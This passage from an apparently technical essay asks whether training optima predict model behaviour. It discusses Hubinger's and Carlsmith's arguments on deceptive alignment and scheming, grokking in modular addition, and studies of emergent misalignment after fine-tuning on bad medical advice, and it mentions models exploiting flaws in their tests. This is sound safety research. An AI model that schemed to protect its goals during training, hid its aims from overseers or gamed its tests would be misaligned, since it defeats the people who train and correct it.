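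Hubinger's comparison of the simplest goal of each kind is more careful, but Carlsmith doubts that the difference in simplicity is large, because schemers and other models both need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward. A schemer can therefore be simpler only in how its weights connect such a concept to its motives. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning substantially outweighs this advantage.

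Carlsmith gives other reasons for doubt. Before a model understands that it is in training, training will tend to remove any long-term goal that leads it to sacrifice reward. Even a model that behaves well to protect its goal may fail to protect it, because training continues to adjust its weights. Carlsmith still puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better than human-level model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and was trained by ordinary methods. This is his personal estimate, based on many arguments rather than on measurement.

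Carlsmith sorts the arguments by whether they concern the route SGD takes or the final properties of the model, and weighs both, rather than dividing his analysis into worlds with high and low path dependence. This seems better, because the route can matter even when runs agree. If every run learns the same things in the same order, that order may be why the final models agree. Hubinger grants that such mixed cases exist and treats his two worlds as a simplification. Carlsmith also doesn't have to decide how path-dependent training is in general, which is difficult when the answer for a single set of models changes with the test.

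Both of Hubinger's analyses assume equal scores. Simplicity can also outweigh a small difference in loss, at least in theory. *You Are What You Eat* presents a result from Bayesian statistics about two solutions, u and v, where u is simpler but has a higher loss. With n training examples, Bayesian inference prefers the simpler solution roughly as long as

n / ln n < (λ_v − λ_u) / (ℓ_u − ℓ_v)

Here ℓ is the loss and λ measures the complexity of a solution. If two solutions differ by 10 in complexity and 0.001 in loss, the favoured solution switches from the simpler one to the one with lower loss at about 117,000 examples. If the losses differ by 0.0001, the switch happens at about 1.4 million. Training on limited data could therefore favour a simpler solution with higher loss, even if the intended behaviour is the only global minimum.

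SGD is not Bayesian inference, so these numbers are not predictions for a real network. The paper does cite a study of small transformers that fits the theory qualitatively. In that study, SGD first approached a simpler, general solution and later moved to a more complex one that memorised its training tasks. A simpler solution does not necessarily behave better, however. The simpler solution was the general one in that study, but the paper is concerned with cases where the simpler solution is a harmful shortcut.

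### The claim that gradients reach distant optima

According to a more sweeping argument, the goals of a very capable model will be close to random. The first premise is that any such model will score well in training whatever its goal, because it can predict that training would otherwise change it, so the gradient would have no effect on the goal. The second premise is that training will eventually reach the best agent the network can represent, whatever route it takes, so the goals of earlier, less capable versions would not survive either.

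Having no gradient does not by itself make a goal random. In the two-weight linear model, the loss does not depend on w₁ − w₂, and without weight decay this difference keeps its starting value. A goal that stops affecting the score might likewise stay as it was. The conclusion that the goal is random therefore depends on the claim that training replaces the earlier agent. The evidence offered for that claim is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises much later.

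Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers a and b modulo 113. It turns each number into an angle, as on a clock face with 113 hours, and adds the angles. It then scores each possible answer c by

Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k runs over five key frequencies, each of which sends the numbers around the clock at a different rate. Every cosine equals 1 for the right answer. With one frequency, the closest wrong answer would still score 0.998, but different frequencies have different near misses, so adding five widens the margin.

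Nanda and colleagues could then track this method separately from memorisation, using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when they keep only the parts of the output at the method's five frequencies. Excluded loss is the training loss when they remove only those frequencies, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them. Each epoch was one update on all the training data.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
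|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The sudden improvement on new sums came after thousands of updates of hidden progress. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) also emphasises that the components responsible for grokking appear before the test loss drops. This is good evidence that the network did not find the general solution by random search.

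Circuit formation began early in a run of 40,000 epochs, but only after the network had memorised its data. During the first 1,400 epochs, the network did not use the frequencies on which it later relied. The early start of circuit formation is therefore not evidence that the gradient pointed towards the general solution from the first step. Restricted loss measures outputs, so it could miss a very weak early pull on the weights towards that solution, but the experiment did not detect one.

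The networks also did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. At the settings used, weight decay multiplied every weight by 0.999 at each update, so a weight with zero gradient would shrink to 37% of its size in 1,000 updates. Memorisation and the general method both fitted the training data, but the general method did so with smaller weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) similarly describes weight decay as removing the frequencies that the final solution does not use.

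Grokking therefore shows that training can move gradually from one solution to a very different one while the training loss stays flat, but not that such a route usually exists. The transformer that failed to learn multiplication is a counterexample, because it could represent a better solution but did not reach it in 60 passes through the data.

Modular addition is also a poor model for goals. A deceptively aligned model differs from an aligned one on inputs that training leaves out, but a network that gets all 12,769 sums right has no other inputs on which to behave differently. Even in this task, the best score does not determine which circuit the network uses. Because 113 is prime, multiplying all five frequencies by the same number gives another circuit that does equally well over the full set of sums, and there are 56 such circuits.

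The measurements also do not carry over easily to other tasks. Nanda and colleagues note that theirs are specific to small networks on one task and cannot predict when grokking will happen. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that exact analysis is difficult even for other operations in modular arithmetic, and that the best measure of progress differs between addition and multiplication.

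### Why fine-tuning on bad advice has broad effects

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A model trained on bad medical advice could become generally harmful, or it could give bad advice about medicine and behave normally elsewhere. Both solutions would fit the data, so this is a rare chance to test predictions about which one training will find.

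Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) compared these solutions in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions unrelated to medicine.

The model still became generally misaligned after good advice from other areas was added, even when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. When the share of bad advice was low enough to remove general misalignment completely, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

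To get a narrow solution, Soligo and colleagues had to penalise changes in the model's behaviour outside medicine. They added the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models on non-medical questions to the loss. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. The model could therefore represent the narrow solution, but ordinary fine-tuning had not found it.

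They trained a narrow and a general version in three ways, always changing only one layer of the network. One method added a fixed vector to the layer's internal signal. The other two added small trainable matrices, called LoRA adapters, of different sizes. The comparison had three parts:

- *Efficiency.* They scaled each solution up and down and measured its loss on the medical data. The general solution reached a lower loss, and it usually did so with smaller changes to the model.
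- *Stability.* They replaced x, the trained weights of a solution, with √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y, where y is random noise perpendicular to x. At every noise level ε, the loss of the narrow solution rose more.
- *Return to the general solution.* They started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. The model became generally misaligned again.

The general solution's lower loss is weaker evidence than it looks, because the narrow solution also had to satisfy a penalty, so one would expect it to do somewhat worse on the medical data alone. The return to the general solution is more informative. Without the penalty, training could have improved the narrow solution while keeping it narrow, but it went back to the general one, which shows that training could reach the general solution from that starting point.

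It is less clear why general misalignment should give a better score on medical questions. One explanation, suggested in the discussion of the results, is that the narrow model needs an internal filter to recognise medical questions, and that the filter sometimes fails. The usual loss penalises rare failures heavily. Suppose the general model always gives the harmful word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If the narrow model gives it 0.6 in 95% of cases and 0.01 in the rest, its average probability rises to 0.57, but its loss also rises, to 0.72. A reasonable objection is that language models recognise medical questions very easily, so the filter should seldom fail. Soligo and colleagues had not tested the explanation.

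Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for other solutions by varying the step-size schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task. They found no strong run with better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss. The model's internal signals on test questions before this fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This suggests that the model's earlier training largely determines which solution is easy to reach, although trying a few schedules can't rule out an alternative.

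Small details of the data can also change the result. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from differences in response length. When the lengths were made comparable, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Narrow fine-tuning did induce misalignment in the study, so its results mainly cast doubt on claims about how permanent or easily reversible the misalignment is.

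The narrow-versus-general comparison supports Christiano's view that a solution's lower loss is a good reason to expect it. The losses help explain the outcome, but researchers measured them only after emergent misalignment had surprised them. No one could have predicted from the medical data alone that general misalignment would score better, because that depended on how the pretrained model already represented harmful behaviour.

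### When the inference is sound, weak or empty

Predicting a trained model's behaviour from the optimum requires all five premises from the first section: the network can represent the solution, nothing scores better, training can reach it, the budget is large enough, and no different solution scores equally well. How far these premises hold varies greatly between predictions.

| Prediction from the best score | Most doubtful premise | Strength |
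|---|---|---|
| A language model learns how common each word is | None | Sound |
| A model exploits a flaw in its tests that it often encounters | Optimality, if other checks penalise it | Fairly strong |
| A policy moves from an answer worth 0.9 to a rare one worth 1 | Budget | Weak |
| A small transformer learns multiplication from answers alone | Reachability or budget | Weak, and false in the experiment |
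| A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice stays normal elsewhere | Uniqueness | Empty, judging from the data alone |
| A very capable model is deceptively aligned | Uniqueness | Empty under Hubinger's assumption |

The inference from the optimum to a trained model's behaviour is sound when the behaviour clearly lowers the loss on common examples and partial progress towards it also lowers the loss. It is weak when a better solution exists but training provides little information about how to reach it. In that case the predicted behaviour may still appear with a different curriculum, more samples or a longer run, but the optimum can't be used to predict when that would happen.

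When several behaviours score equally well, we can't infer from the optimum which one a trained model will have. Hubinger's case for deceptive alignment may still be right, but it has to rest on claims about inductive bias, which are much less certain than the claim that a capable deceptive model would score well. Optimistic predictions need the same kind of support, because a perfect score in training doesn't favour an aligned model over a deceptive one if both would get it.

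Christiano's version of the inference is easier to defend because it compares two solutions and does not require training to reach the global minimum. If a model does A, and B scores clearly better, then training will probably move it from A to B as long as small steps towards B improve the score. The comparison must use the scores given in training, including the graders' mistakes. It must also allow for how often the difference matters, because a large advantage on one example in a million may influence the weights less than a small preference for simplicity.
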